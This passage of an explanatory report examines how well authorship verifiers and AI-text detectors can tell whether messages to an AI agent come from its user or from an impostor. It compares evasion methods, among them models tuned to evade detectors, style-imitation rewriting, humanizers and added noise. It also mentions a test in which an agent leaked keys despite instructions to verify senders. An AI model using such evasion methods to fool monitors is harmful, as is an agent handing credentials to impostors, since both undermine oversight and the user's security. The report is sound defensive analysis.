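| Model tuned to evade a detector | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.96 |
| None (models used for rewriting) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Generic paraphrasing | 0.59 to 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Prompting meant to fool detectors | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
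| Existing ways of imitating a style | 0.69 to 0.89 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.98 |

The style-based detector scored at least 0.87 throughout, and 0.96 even against models tuned specifically to evade it. The other two detectors did not perform well even on unaltered text, probably in part because the comments were so short.

The comparison somewhat favors the style-based detector, because it had 100 examples from the original models and the others had none. Rivera Soto and colleagues gave the same examples to a detector that used embeddings of meaning. It averaged 0.73 across the tests, compared with 0.95 for the style-based detector, so the examples alone don't explain the result. Performance usually fell only a little when the examples came from a different model than the one that wrote the text, which matters when a monitor can't identify the impostor's model.

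Rivera Soto and colleagues think style is hard to disguise because no generic human style exists. A model that learns to avoid what one detector flags as machine writing still won't necessarily write like any actual person. The attack that came closest to hiding its style, at 0.87, also made the text easier for Binoculars to detect, raising its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92. So a monitor that uses both kinds of detector is harder to evade than one that uses either alone.

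Surprisal is much easier to change. In one example, a model's comment about a television series had a perplexity of 19. A version from a model tuned to evade detection had a perplexity of 67, and a version rewritten in a more human style had 139. A monitor that flags only overly predictable text would probably miss the last two.

### When more texts are available

Rewriting a text to imitate a specific person's style can defeat checks on a single text, including checks based on style. Averaging the monitor's scores over several texts can restore detection. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured this with a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates of up to 1%. The table gives their results for blog posts that began as output from newer models.

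| Blog posts pooled | AUROC up to a 1% false positive rate | Approximate detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 95% |
| 25 | 1.00 | nearly 100% |

(The detection rates are conversions. They average over false positive rates from 0 to 1% and assume the usual scaling, in which 0.5 is guessing.)

Each post had at most 128 tokens, about the length of a short email, so ten of them would be a realistic amount of text for Dan's monitor. But detection was easiest on blogs. With ten texts, the score was only 0.68 for Reddit comments and 0.62 for Amazon reviews, which correspond to detection rates of roughly 35% and 25%. The researchers had trained their rewriting system on Reddit, and they suggest that it transferred poorly to the more formal blogs.

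A real monitor would probably do worse than these scores. For each number of texts, Rivera Soto and colleagues reported the best of nine detectors, but a monitor has to choose its detector in advance. Their test collections also contain only one text per person, so the pools seem to mix different people's writing, although the paper elsewhere describes them as documents by one author. Mixing people averages out their individual quirks, but if Dan happens to write a bit like a machine, ten of his emails will still look a bit machine-written on average.

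Pooling in this way doesn't test variability either. It asks whether the average score looks more like a machine's than a person's.

### Variation that follows the occasion

Style embeddings therefore seem to be a better sign of machine writing than surprisal. Changing a single sampling setting shifts surprisal and lexical diversity, while traces of machine style survive most generic rewriting. It is unknown whether an impostor can fake the variance between emails, because these experiments didn't compare sets of imitations with sets of texts by the same person.

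In principle, adding noise should defeat a simple variance test. Suppose again that Dan's sentence lengths have a variance of 42.5, of which 30 comes from the occasion and 12.5 from mood and chance. A model whose sentence lengths don't depend on the occasion could match the total by making some emails wordy and others terse at random. The test would not detect the model, however many emails the monitor had.

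But Dan's variation has a pattern. He is curt with the team and careful with the lawyers, so two emails to the lawyers should be more alike than one to each. A monitor can check for this by sorting the emails by occasion and computing:

- F = variation between occasions / variation within occasions

F is the ratio of two variance estimates, scaled so that it averages a little over 1 when the occasion makes no difference. With four emails for each of five occasions, the ratio for Dan would be around (12.5 + 4 × 30)/12.5, or 10.6. If the data are normally distributed, a monitor that flags any set with an F below 1.8 would wrongly flag Dan about 5% of the time and detect the random model about 82% of the time.

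That takes 20 emails, a reliable way to sort them and a good estimate, from the archive, of how much the occasion normally affects Dan's emails. It would also fail if the model adapted to the occasion as Dan does, which a capable chatbot might do if given examples of his emails to each group. The proposed experiment with 100 people and matched occasions could test this if researchers also ran it at several temperatures, with and without rewriting, and measured how much of the variance the occasion explains.

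## How often do authorship verification and AI-text detection get it wrong?

Dan's monitor would run any variability test alongside an ordinary verifier or an AI-text detector, so their own error rates matter. Verifiers make many mistakes even when nobody is imitating anyone. The best detectors now flag almost no text that a person wrote alone, but they do flag text that a person wrote with a model's help. If that person is Dan, the flag is a false alarm.

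### One review against another

In Gupta and Ishihara's benchmark of 2,144 Amazon reviewers, the gap between LUAR's average distances for same-author and different-author pairs was 2.46 standard deviations. To turn that gap into error rates, suppose that both sets of distances follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. A threshold halfway between the two averages is then 1.23 standard deviations from each:

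- error rate in each direction = Φ(−2.46/2) = Φ(−1.23) ≈ 11%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. The monitor would reject about one in nine genuine reviews and accept about one in nine reviews written by a stranger.

No company would put up with losing one real email in nine, but a looser threshold would catch fewer strangers.

| Genuine reviews wrongly rejected | Strangers' reviews correctly rejected |
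|---|---|
| 11% | 89% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 26% |

The bell-curve assumption predicts an AUROC of Φ(2.46/√2), or 0.959, and Gupta and Ishihara measured 0.961. It fits less well for the weakest of their six embeddings, where it predicts 0.81 and they measured 0.88. Even for LUAR, the best threshold was 0.265 rather than the halfway point of 0.284, which suggests that same-author distances are less spread out than different-author ones.

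These figures are for 700-word texts, a length that makes verification easier, but other parts of the test made it harder. The verifier compared one review with one other review, while Dan's monitor has hundreds of known emails. It also couldn't recognise people by what they tend to buy, because no reviewer had two reviews in the same product category.

### Journalists and their tweets

People write tweets differently from articles. In *CROSSNEWS*, Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects authorship verification, using 100 news articles and 100 tweets by each of 500 journalists. The verifiers had to decide whether two texts had the same author. Half the pairs did, so guessing would score 50%. Because single tweets are short, the researchers joined them into texts of at least 500 characters.

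| Method | Two articles | Two sets of tweets | An article and tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams (short strings of words and characters) | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| LUAR, retrained on journalists | 74% | 73% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted with a list of style features | 76% | 85% | 59% |
| SELMA, an embedding from a language model | 86% | 66% | 79% |

(The 85% needs some caution. The F1 score reported with it, another measure of accuracy, is too low for a test with equal numbers of each kind of pair.)

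LUAR had an error rate of about 26% on pairs of articles, more than twice the 11% implied by its results on Amazon reviews. One possible reason is that editors rewrite journalists' work and a house style makes colleagues sound alike.

Accuracy also hides which kind of mistake a verifier makes. Let t be the share of same-author pairs it accepts and f the share of different-author pairs it accepts. With equal numbers of each:

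- accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2
- F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

Solving the two equations gives both error rates. PPM, a method based on text compression, had trained on pairs of articles. When it had to compare an article with tweets, its accuracy was 53.4% and its F1 was 0.177, which means it accepted about 10% of the genuine pairs (t) and about 3% of the false ones (f). Although its accuracy was close to chance, its errors were mostly rejections of genuine pairs, because nearly every tweet looked unlike nearly every article. A monitor that had only Dan's contracts for comparison might wrongly reject his chat messages in the same way. SELMA did much better across genres, but it still rejected about 15% of the genuine pairs and accepted about 28% of the false ones.

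Almost all of these journalists wrote mainly about one subject, so a verifier could do fairly well by checking whether two texts were on the same topic, such as cricket. Ma and colleagues removed that clue by testing only texts on global politics. On articles, accuracy fell by 3 points for LUAR and 6 for n-grams. On tweets, it fell further, from 73% to 62% for LUAR, from 85% to 66% for the prompted Llama model, and from 69% to 52% for n-grams. Anyone impersonating Dan will write about staging servers, as Dan does, so the lower figures are a better guide to how accurate his monitor would be.

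Having a large archive of each person's writing helps. In a second experiment, the software had 30 known texts by each of the 500 journalists and had to pick the author of a new one. N-grams chose correctly for 61% of articles, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The rate was 24% for tweets, and 8% when the known texts were articles and the new one was a tweet. Restricting the texts to one topic improved n-gram accuracy on this task, from 46% to 66% for articles by 75 journalists. Ma and colleagues suggest that with many known texts per person, a change of subject is mostly noise. That is another reason to compare Dan's Monday updates only with earlier Monday updates.

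### What PAN measures now

PAN, a yearly series of competitions in text forensics, is the usual source for the state of the art. It ran contests in verifying human authors for years, but it now focuses on machine-generated text. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) lists five tasks, none of which is to determine whether one person wrote two separate texts.

*Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest recent contest, in which twelve teams judged whether the author changed between each pair of neighbouring sentences in documents assembled from Reddit posts. The best F1 was 0.96 on documents that mixed topics and 0.83 on documents that stayed on one topic. A program that never reported a change would have scored about 0.45.

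These scores look high for single sentences, given how badly verifiers do on tweets, perhaps because the contestants trained on thousands of documents from the same four forums. A program might also partly succeed by detecting whether the second sentence follows on from the first, a clue that wouldn't help anyone compare two of Dan's emails. Topic doesn't fully explain the drop from 0.96 to 0.83, because the organisers also made the sentences in the harder documents more alike in style.

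### Why a court wants a ratio

Two emails at distances of 0.26 and 0.27 from Dan's known writing are practically the same evidence. With a threshold of 0.265, a verifier that only answers yes or no would accept one and reject the other. A likelihood ratio avoids this. Under the bell-curve assumption, the Amazon figures give:

- ln LR = 34.7 × (0.284 − distance)

The number 34.7 is the gap between the two averages divided by the variance. The email at 0.26 has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favour of Dan, and the one at 0.27 has a ratio of 1.6. Both ratios are weak evidence that Dan wrote the emails. A typical same-author pair, at 0.197, has a ratio of about 21.

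Forensic scientists also recommend likelihood ratios to courts because a ratio covers only the evidence from the writing, which the court can then combine with the other evidence. To say "Dan wrote this", an expert would have to weigh everything else in the case, such as who knew Dan's password and where he was that night. That is the court's job, and the linguist may know nothing about the other evidence.

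All this depends on calibration, which means making the ratios mean what they say. If a calibrated system assigns a ratio of 10, such scores should turn up ten times as often for same-author pairs as for different-author pairs. The usual method is to take many pairs whose authorship is known and fit a line:

- ln LR = a + b × score

A system can rank pairs perfectly well and still be badly calibrated. If a programming error tripled every ln LR, the AUROC wouldn't change at all, but a ratio of 21 would become about 9,000. In court, that could be the difference between a hint and a conviction. Forensic scientists therefore also compute a cost that punishes confident mistakes:

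- C = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A system that always outputs a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, has a cost of 1, and lower is better. Wrongly giving text by a different author a ratio of 21 adds about 4.5 to the second sum before averaging, while a ratio of 9,000 adds about 13.

The pairs used for calibration also have to resemble the case being judged. Suppose that in short emails the two averages stay the same, but the distances become so noisy that the gap between the averages shrinks from 2.46 standard deviations to 1. The true ratio for a typical genuine email would then be exp(1²/2), or about 1.6, but a monitor calibrated on 700-word reviews would still report 21. Calibrating on strangers' writing would be just as misleading for impostors.

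### Detectors with a limit on false alarms

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited three commercial AI-text detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open one based on the language model RoBERTa. Their collection has 1,992 passages in six genres, from news to restaurant reviews and résumés, with AI versions by four models current in mid-2025.

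They argue that whoever uses a detector should start from the false alarms they can tolerate, which they call a policy cap:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.5%.
2. Adjust each detector's threshold until it stays under that cap.
3. Compare how much AI text each detector still catches.

Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap on false positives and still caught AI text reliably. It also remained reliable on passages of under 50 words and on AI text rewritten by StealthGPT, a "humanizer" designed to get past detectors. OriginalityAI and GPTZero were unsuitable for very short texts, and text rewritten by StealthGPT could evade both. Jabarian and Imas declare no financial ties to any of the companies.

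A false positive cap as low as 0.5% is hard to verify with a collection of this size. The 1,992 passages average 332 per genre. Even if all 332 were human and a detector flagged none, its true false positive rate for that genre could be as high as 0.9%. A detector that still works on text from one humanizer can also be evaded in other ways. Pangram missed nearly all the passages by models that Chakrabarty and colleagues had fine-tuned on an author's books.

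PAN's 2025 contest shows how much detectors differ. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 24 teams on novels, essays and news. One entry, Basani and Chen's DivEye, detects AI text by how surprisal varies within it, which makes it the contest's closest equivalent to a test for low variability.

| System | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | F1 |
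|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, a fine-tuned Qwen model | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.989 |
| DivEye (17th place) | 8.4% | 16.0% | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa (21st place) | 100% | 0% | 0.906 |
| Binoculars, run by the organisers for comparison | 26.3% | 17.3% | 0.866 |

The RoBERTa system flagged every human text as AI-written, yet it had a higher F1 than DivEye. The problem was its threshold, because its scores did help distinguish human from AI text (AUROC 0.864). Binoculars would have raised fewer false alarms if the organisers hadn't tuned it for overall accuracy.

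Telling a model to write like a seven-year-old got many texts past most of the detectors, but not past the winning detector. That detector had serious trouble only with texts run through a paraphrasing program. It missed 42% of them, but the program often turned the texts into gibberish.

The detectors also wrongly flagged an average of 15% of the texts in one set of 22 written by humans. Most of these false alarms came from two texts, a recent introduction to language models and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all of the false alarms to those two, but two texts out of 22 can't produce a rate above 9%. Dan's careful emails to the lawyers may read a little like a treaty, so they could be wrongly flagged too.

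PAN's 2026 test came closer to impersonation because the organisers told the models to mimic a specific human author (*Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, 2026). Condrey (2026) reports in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* that one system scored 0.979 on the 2025 test and 0.891 on the new one, where it came seventh. If both figures are AUROCs and the system's scores follow bell curves, its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate would have dropped from about 71% to 28%. The drop can't be attributed to mimicry alone, since the 2025 texts already included pastiches of novelists and the organisers had promised surprises in the new test, such as unfamiliar models.

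### One false alarm in 9,687 texts

The lowest error rates come from a December 2026 study by Desai and colleagues, who gave ordinary chatbots one text at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. On about 36,000 documents from 24 collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-written and Gemini flagged one.

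After a perfect score on 9,687 texts, the actual false positive rate could still be up to about 0.03%, but that is far lower than any verifier can achieve. This accuracy is also recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the wording correctly only 55% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

One of the authors works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Both detectors with almost no false alarms therefore come from companies that employ one of their testers. Desai and colleagues list these affiliations. Jabarian and Imas had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier version of Pangram.

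The choice of texts matters more for Dan. The researchers sensibly left out human texts that they thought a machine might have translated or added to, but this removed some of the hard cases. On 812 news articles published after the models' release, Gemini's rate of apparent false alarms rose to 0.5%. Nobody knows whether those were mistakes, because the only evidence that humans wrote the articles was that Pangram had classified them that way. The documents averaged 751 words, and the genres the paper describes don't include email.

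A false alarm can do harm even if a detector is rarely wrong. In May 2026, people publicly accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of having used AI. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. The stakes may be lower for Dan, but a false alarm from his monitor could still lock him out of his account while the staging server is down.

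### Naming the writer

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the person who wrote a text, without giving them writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so it can't have memorised them. When given a list of 3,672 reviewers, it correctly named the reviewer for 76% of a sample of the reviews. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers weren't on the list.

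How often the model identifies a writer depends heavily on its familiarity with them. The researchers had Fable 5.2 rate its familiarity with each reviewer from 0 to 3. It named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the past year on the same forum, and 2% of comments by users with none.

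Fable 5.2 also did better with longer stories, identifying who wrote 43% of those with more than 4,000 words but only 14% of those with fewer than 500, although each group had only about 30 stories.

So this kind of naming might work for the company's founder, who posts in public, but not for Dan.

The models also rely on a text's content, which an impostor can copy. In one test, Opus 5.5 had to name researchers likely to be working on the problem in each of 34 recent papers. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text and asked who wrote it. A message full of details about Dan's project would point to Dan even if someone else wrote it.

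### When Dan lets a model write the draft

The hardest false alarm to avoid is an email that a model drafted or polished for Dan with his approval, because a detector correctly identifies the wording as machine-made even though no one is impersonating him.

Desai and colleagues tested texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. The six leading chatbots recognised the prose as AI-written in 77% to 81% of cases. Some of the changes were tiny. In the lightest edits from one collection, the model had altered a median of only 2% of the words. (The researchers didn't score Pangram on these texts, because it doesn't count such light editing as AI writing.)

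The same chatbots correctly attributed the ideas to a human at least 96% of the time. But if the monitor let through every machine-written email whose idea came from a person, it would also let through a thief's request for the staging credentials.

Suppose Dan uses a model for a fifth of his emails, a detector flags 80% of those, and it flags 0.01% of the emails he writes alone. His false positive rate is:

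- 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 80% ≈ 16%

Nearly all of it comes from the assisted emails, so making the detector even more accurate on purely human text would hardly help. Telling degrees of assistance apart is harder. In a second PAN contest in 2025, software had to sort texts into six kinds, such as human text polished by a machine and machine text edited by a human. The best system had an F1 of 0.65, according to Bevendorff and colleagues.

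Dan could rewrite the draft until he thought it sounded like him. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people do this with texts where they felt personal style mattered, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each person wrote two texts alone. For four more texts, they listed the details to include, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to sound like themselves. The researchers then compared the texts using LUAR.

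Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style by 0.55 standard deviations and away from the model's by 0.41. But the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the person's, by 1.43 standard deviations. Some of that gap would exist without editing or a model, because people's unassisted texts were for different tasks, and people write eulogies differently from wedding vows. Even so, the edited texts were closer to other people's edited texts than to the same person's unassisted writing.

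The participants rated their edited texts as just as typical of their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft than write alone in future. So Dan may sincerely tell his monitor that an email sounds exactly like him even when LUAR scores it as closer to o4-mini's style than to his own.

Some of the edits that brought a text closer to its writer were typos and odd punctuation, which a spellchecker or a last polish by the model would remove. A heavily assisted text may keep almost nothing that identifies its writer. Pangram labelled about half of 1,559 recent public peer reviews as AI-generated, and the models Desai and colleagues tested identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the rest.

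A monitor could add Dan's assisted emails to his archive to learn to accept them, but an impostor who used the same assistant would then look more like Dan. Emails from different senders may also become more alike, since Baumler and colleagues found that different people's edited drafts were considerably more similar than texts they wrote alone.

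## What do these error rates imply for checking who is behind an agent's messages?

Impostors probably write very few of the messages that agents receive, so most of the messages that even an accurate check flags can be genuine. Suppose a company's agents receive a million messages in employees' names, impostors wrote 100 of them, and a check catches 90 of those. The share of flagged messages that impostors wrote then depends on the false positive rate.

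| False positive rate | Impersonations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

On text that people wrote without a model's help, the best AI-text detectors achieve the false positive rate in the bottom row. But if everyone at the company let a model draft a fifth of their emails, as Dan did in the earlier example, the false positive rate would be about 16%, and only one flag in about 1,800 would be correct.

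Likelihood ratios give the same results:

- odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Before the check, the odds of impersonation are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. At a 5% false positive rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%. A ratio of 18 is decent evidence, but the starting odds are so low that impersonation remains unlikely. At a 0.01% false positive rate, the ratio is 9,000, which raises the odds to 9,000 to 10,000, a probability of 47%.

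The base rate in this example is invented, and a company can raise the real rate by checking only risky requests, such as emails that ask for passwords. If impostors write one in 100 of those emails, 15% of flagged emails come from impostors at a 5% false positive rate, and 99% do at a 0.01% rate.

### When a flag is worth acting on

A flag that is nearly always wrong can still justify a cheap precaution. Asking Dan to confirm a request makes sense when:

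- probability of impersonation × loss if it succeeds > cost of asking

Suppose leaked credentials would cost the company $100,000 and a question costs $2 of Dan's time. Asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of impersonation is above one in 50,000. A flag from the 5% check puts that probability at about one in 560, which makes the expected loss about $180, so the agent should ask.

But if the probability of impersonation is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 per request, so without the style check the agent should ask about every request. The check is useful mainly because it lets the agent skip the question when a request isn't flagged. The probability of impersonation is then about one in 95,000 and the expected loss is about $1, which is less than the question costs.

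Skipping questions also helps because people who get too many start clicking "allow" without reading. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks that flood someone with login prompts until they approve one.

The saving depends on the check still catching 90% of impostors. If they learn to evade it and the detection rate drops to 50%, the expected loss from an unflagged request is about $5, and the agent should go back to asking every time.

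### Nine messages instead of one

A monitor can reduce its errors by averaging the scores of several messages. In the Amazon example, genuine and false pairs were on average 2.46 standard deviations apart, which gave an error rate of 11% in each direction. Averaging n independent scores leaves the gap unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n:

- error rate = Φ(−2.46 × √n / 2)

For nine messages this is Φ(−3.69), or about 0.01%. However, the formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the errors of any two messages have a correlation of ρ, the nine messages are worth fewer independent ones:

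- effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With a ρ of 0.3, nine messages count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6.

| Messages | Error rate, independent | Error rate, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 25 | under one in a billion | 1.6% |
| No limit | 0 | 1.2% |

With correlated errors, no number of messages would get the error rate below 1.2%, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3.

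The verifier's errors on one impostor's messages are likely to be correlated, because the same model usually writes all of them from the same instructions and the same samples of Dan's emails. If its version of Dan fools the verifier once, it will probably do so again. If the model wrote the same email every time, averaging nine emails would give no more information than checking one, though a variance test would catch that model easily. Errors on Dan's real emails can be correlated too. If he starts dictating his emails on the train, they will all differ from his archive in much the same way.

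The 0.3 is only an assumption. The pools that Rivera Soto and colleagues tested seem to mix different people's writing, so their errors are probably less correlated than those of one model imitating Dan.

Ignoring the correlation between emails can make a monitor nearly certain on weak evidence. Suppose ten emails each have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an impersonation. If they are independent, the monitor can multiply the ratios to get about a million, which turns prior odds of 1 to 10,000 into a 99% probability of impersonation. With a correlation of 0.3, the ten emails count as only about 2.7 independent ones, so the combined ratio is about 42 and the probability is 0.4%.

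Pooling also comes too late for a single urgent instruction, and averaging one forged email with Dan's last eight genuine ones doesn't help. The forgery moves the average by only a ninth of the gap between genuine and forged emails, while averaging reduces the noise to a third, so the separation falls from 2.46 to 0.82 standard deviations. The error rate would be 34%, three times the rate from testing the forged email alone.

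### An agent that takes orders from its user

If an email in Dan's name gets a suspicious score, his agent can reasonably hold the request and ask him about it. The agent has to ask through a channel the impostor doesn't control, such as an app on Dan's phone, because an impostor with his email password could reply "yes". The agent should also name the action, for example "Send the staging credentials to this address?" Dan would then be approving the action itself, so it wouldn't matter whether he or a model had worded the request.

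The confirmation shouldn't ask for Dan's password. NIST points out that agents can use requests for extra input to collect credentials and then impersonate the user. It also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. Dan might approve a whole deployment once instead of answering twelve questions about it.

Nearly all flags are false alarms at realistic base rates, so a flag doesn't justify locking Dan out or reporting an attack. A good score doesn't justify releasing credentials either. For the most damaging actions, the company should require confirmation whatever the score, and software outside the language model should enforce that requirement. In the Varonis test, the agent leaked the keys even though it had instructions to verify senders.

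### An organisation that reviews an account

Pooling is more useful when a company wants to know whether someone took over Dan's account last month, because the company already has the emails and can take its time. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that anyone deciding whether a source is authentic should use several writing samples, especially where a false accusation would do serious harm. They note that the organisations making these decisions often already have the samples. Teachers keep old essays, conference chairs can pool one reviewer's reviews, and platforms store years of posts.

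Reviewing many accounts brings back the base-rate problem, though. Suppose a company checks 10,000 accounts, and impostors have taken over five of them. If it uses nine correlated emails from each account, with an error rate of about 2%, it would probably flag all five, but also about 200 innocent accounts.

That would be good enough to decide which login records to examine first. A flag could also justify ending an account's open sessions and asking its owner about particular emails, but not disciplining anyone. Jabarian and Imas recommend setting the threshold according to which mistake would do more harm, so a company could use a low threshold for checking login records and a much higher one for contacting someone's manager.

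Even a very high threshold wouldn't protect Dan if he had started using a writing assistant last month, because his style would really have changed.

### Agents that write to each other

A perfect AI-text detector would flag every message in a contract negotiation between two companies' agents. The companies need to know which agent sent a message and on whose behalf, and style is weak evidence of either. An agent's style depends largely on its model and instructions, which its operator can change quickly. An impostor with the same model and a copy of the instructions could reproduce the style almost exactly.

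Some evidence about such agents comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Many agents there have a file called SOUL.md that describes their values and voice. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a post in which an agent called eudaemon_0 warned that these files are exposed.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) studied 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first two weeks of the forum Moltbook. Anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name, and the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million registered agents. So even a valid agent name was weak evidence of who was behind a message.

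Li's data also include four accounts that a test for unusually uniform text would have missed. They wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of the total at the time. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which led Li to attribute all four accounts to one operator. But each account's comments were less alike than an ordinary account's, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258.

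Li acknowledges that this diversity is evidence against a single operator and suggests that there were several operators, or that one operator used varied prompts. The similarity scores may also reflect topic more than style, since the accounts replied to many kinds of posts.

### Do regular posting times reveal an agent?

Li also used timing to separate agents that ran on their own from those that a person was prompting. OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, while a person would interrupt the rhythm, and measured this with the coefficient of variation:

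- CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this rule, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

*Form Without Function* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Of the 100 agents it examined from among Moltbook's most active, 99 were irregular, with a CoV of at least 0.7. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and many were under one. The study treats this pace as a clear sign of automation because people don't keep it up.

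The studies conflict partly because a machine can work in bursts. Suppose an agent runs every four hours and posts three times, five seconds apart, on each run. The gaps between posts repeat as 5 seconds, 5 seconds and almost four hours, which gives a CoV of about 1.4. Li's rule would classify this mechanical agent as human-influenced. Li excluded comments to reduce this problem, but posts can also come in bursts. By contrast, Dan's Monday updates would have a CoV close to zero and count as autonomous.

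Li's main evidence for the rule is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing. Li says this is because regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. But elsewhere, Li attributes a rise in regular agents over the first few days to the fact that they didn't need manual reconfiguration. Both findings could be right because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. Timing also had no significant association with the content of the posts or with the owners' profiles, so neither supports the classification.

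Speed is better evidence of automation than regularity. *Autoreflection* reports that eudaemon_0 posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, 48% of them less than five seconds after the one before. Some comments of 500 to 760 characters arrived within thousandths of a second of each other, which no one could type. (Moltbook nevertheless suspended the account for a while after it failed a test meant to prove that it was an AI.)

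*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found a similar pattern on a marketplace where agents pay people to do tasks. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. The study also looked for other signs, such as reused templates, because people can post through a programming interface too.

Fast posting shows that software sent the messages, but a person could have written them all beforehand. An impostor can also program the software to wait between messages. Timing is more useful for linking accounts, as with the 12-second gaps, than for identifying who is behind one of them. It can't help with a single email to Dan's agent.

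### What a signature proves

A digital signature doesn't depend on style or timing. Dan has a private key, which is a secret number stored on his laptop, and his agent has the matching public key. Signing then works like this:

1. Dan's mail program computes a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature.
3. The agent computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

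The signature check fails if anyone changes a word of the message. An attacker without the private key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so an email from a Gmail account would fail the check however well it imitated Dan. The signed text should include the time and the recipient, or an attacker could resend an old request.

A valid signature proves that a person or program with control of the key signed this exact text, but not who composed it. Dan may have signed a chatbot's draft, a thief may have his unlocked laptop, or his own agent may be using the key to sign whatever it writes. Jamie Starbuck had his wife's passwords, and if she had kept a signing key on a computer he could use, his emails would have passed this check too.

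Signatures also make style flags less reliable, because they leave fewer impostors to find. Suppose signatures stop 95 of the 100 impostors in the original example. The style check with a 5% false positive rate would still raise about 50,000 false alarms but catch only four or five impersonations. About one flag in 11,000 would identify a real impersonation, compared with one in 560 before. The remaining five impostors would have stolen a key, though, so style may be one of the few clues left.

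The table compares signatures with other checks that don't depend on style.

| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message | The key's holder signed this exact text | A thief or an agent may be using the key |
| Login or access token | The sender has a valid login or token | Someone may have copied it |
| Agent's own identifier | A particular agent sent the message | The agent may be following an attacker's orders |
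| Log | The system recorded the action under this identity | Someone else may have used that identity |
| Watermark | A particular company's model probably helped write the text | Dan or an impostor may have used the model |
| Content credential | A particular tool made or processed the file | The file's contents may be false |

Many systems use access tokens, strings of characters that let software connect to a service without a password. NIST stresses that ordinary tokens don't prove identity, because anyone who gets one can use it, and developers often leave them in readable files. A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

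### Giving the agent its own name

If Dan gives an agent his login, everything it does appears in the records as Dan's work. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The records could then show that Dan's writing assistant sent an email on his behalf. That would distinguish an assistant working for Dan from a model working for an impostor, which verification and AI-text detection couldn't do together even if both were perfect.

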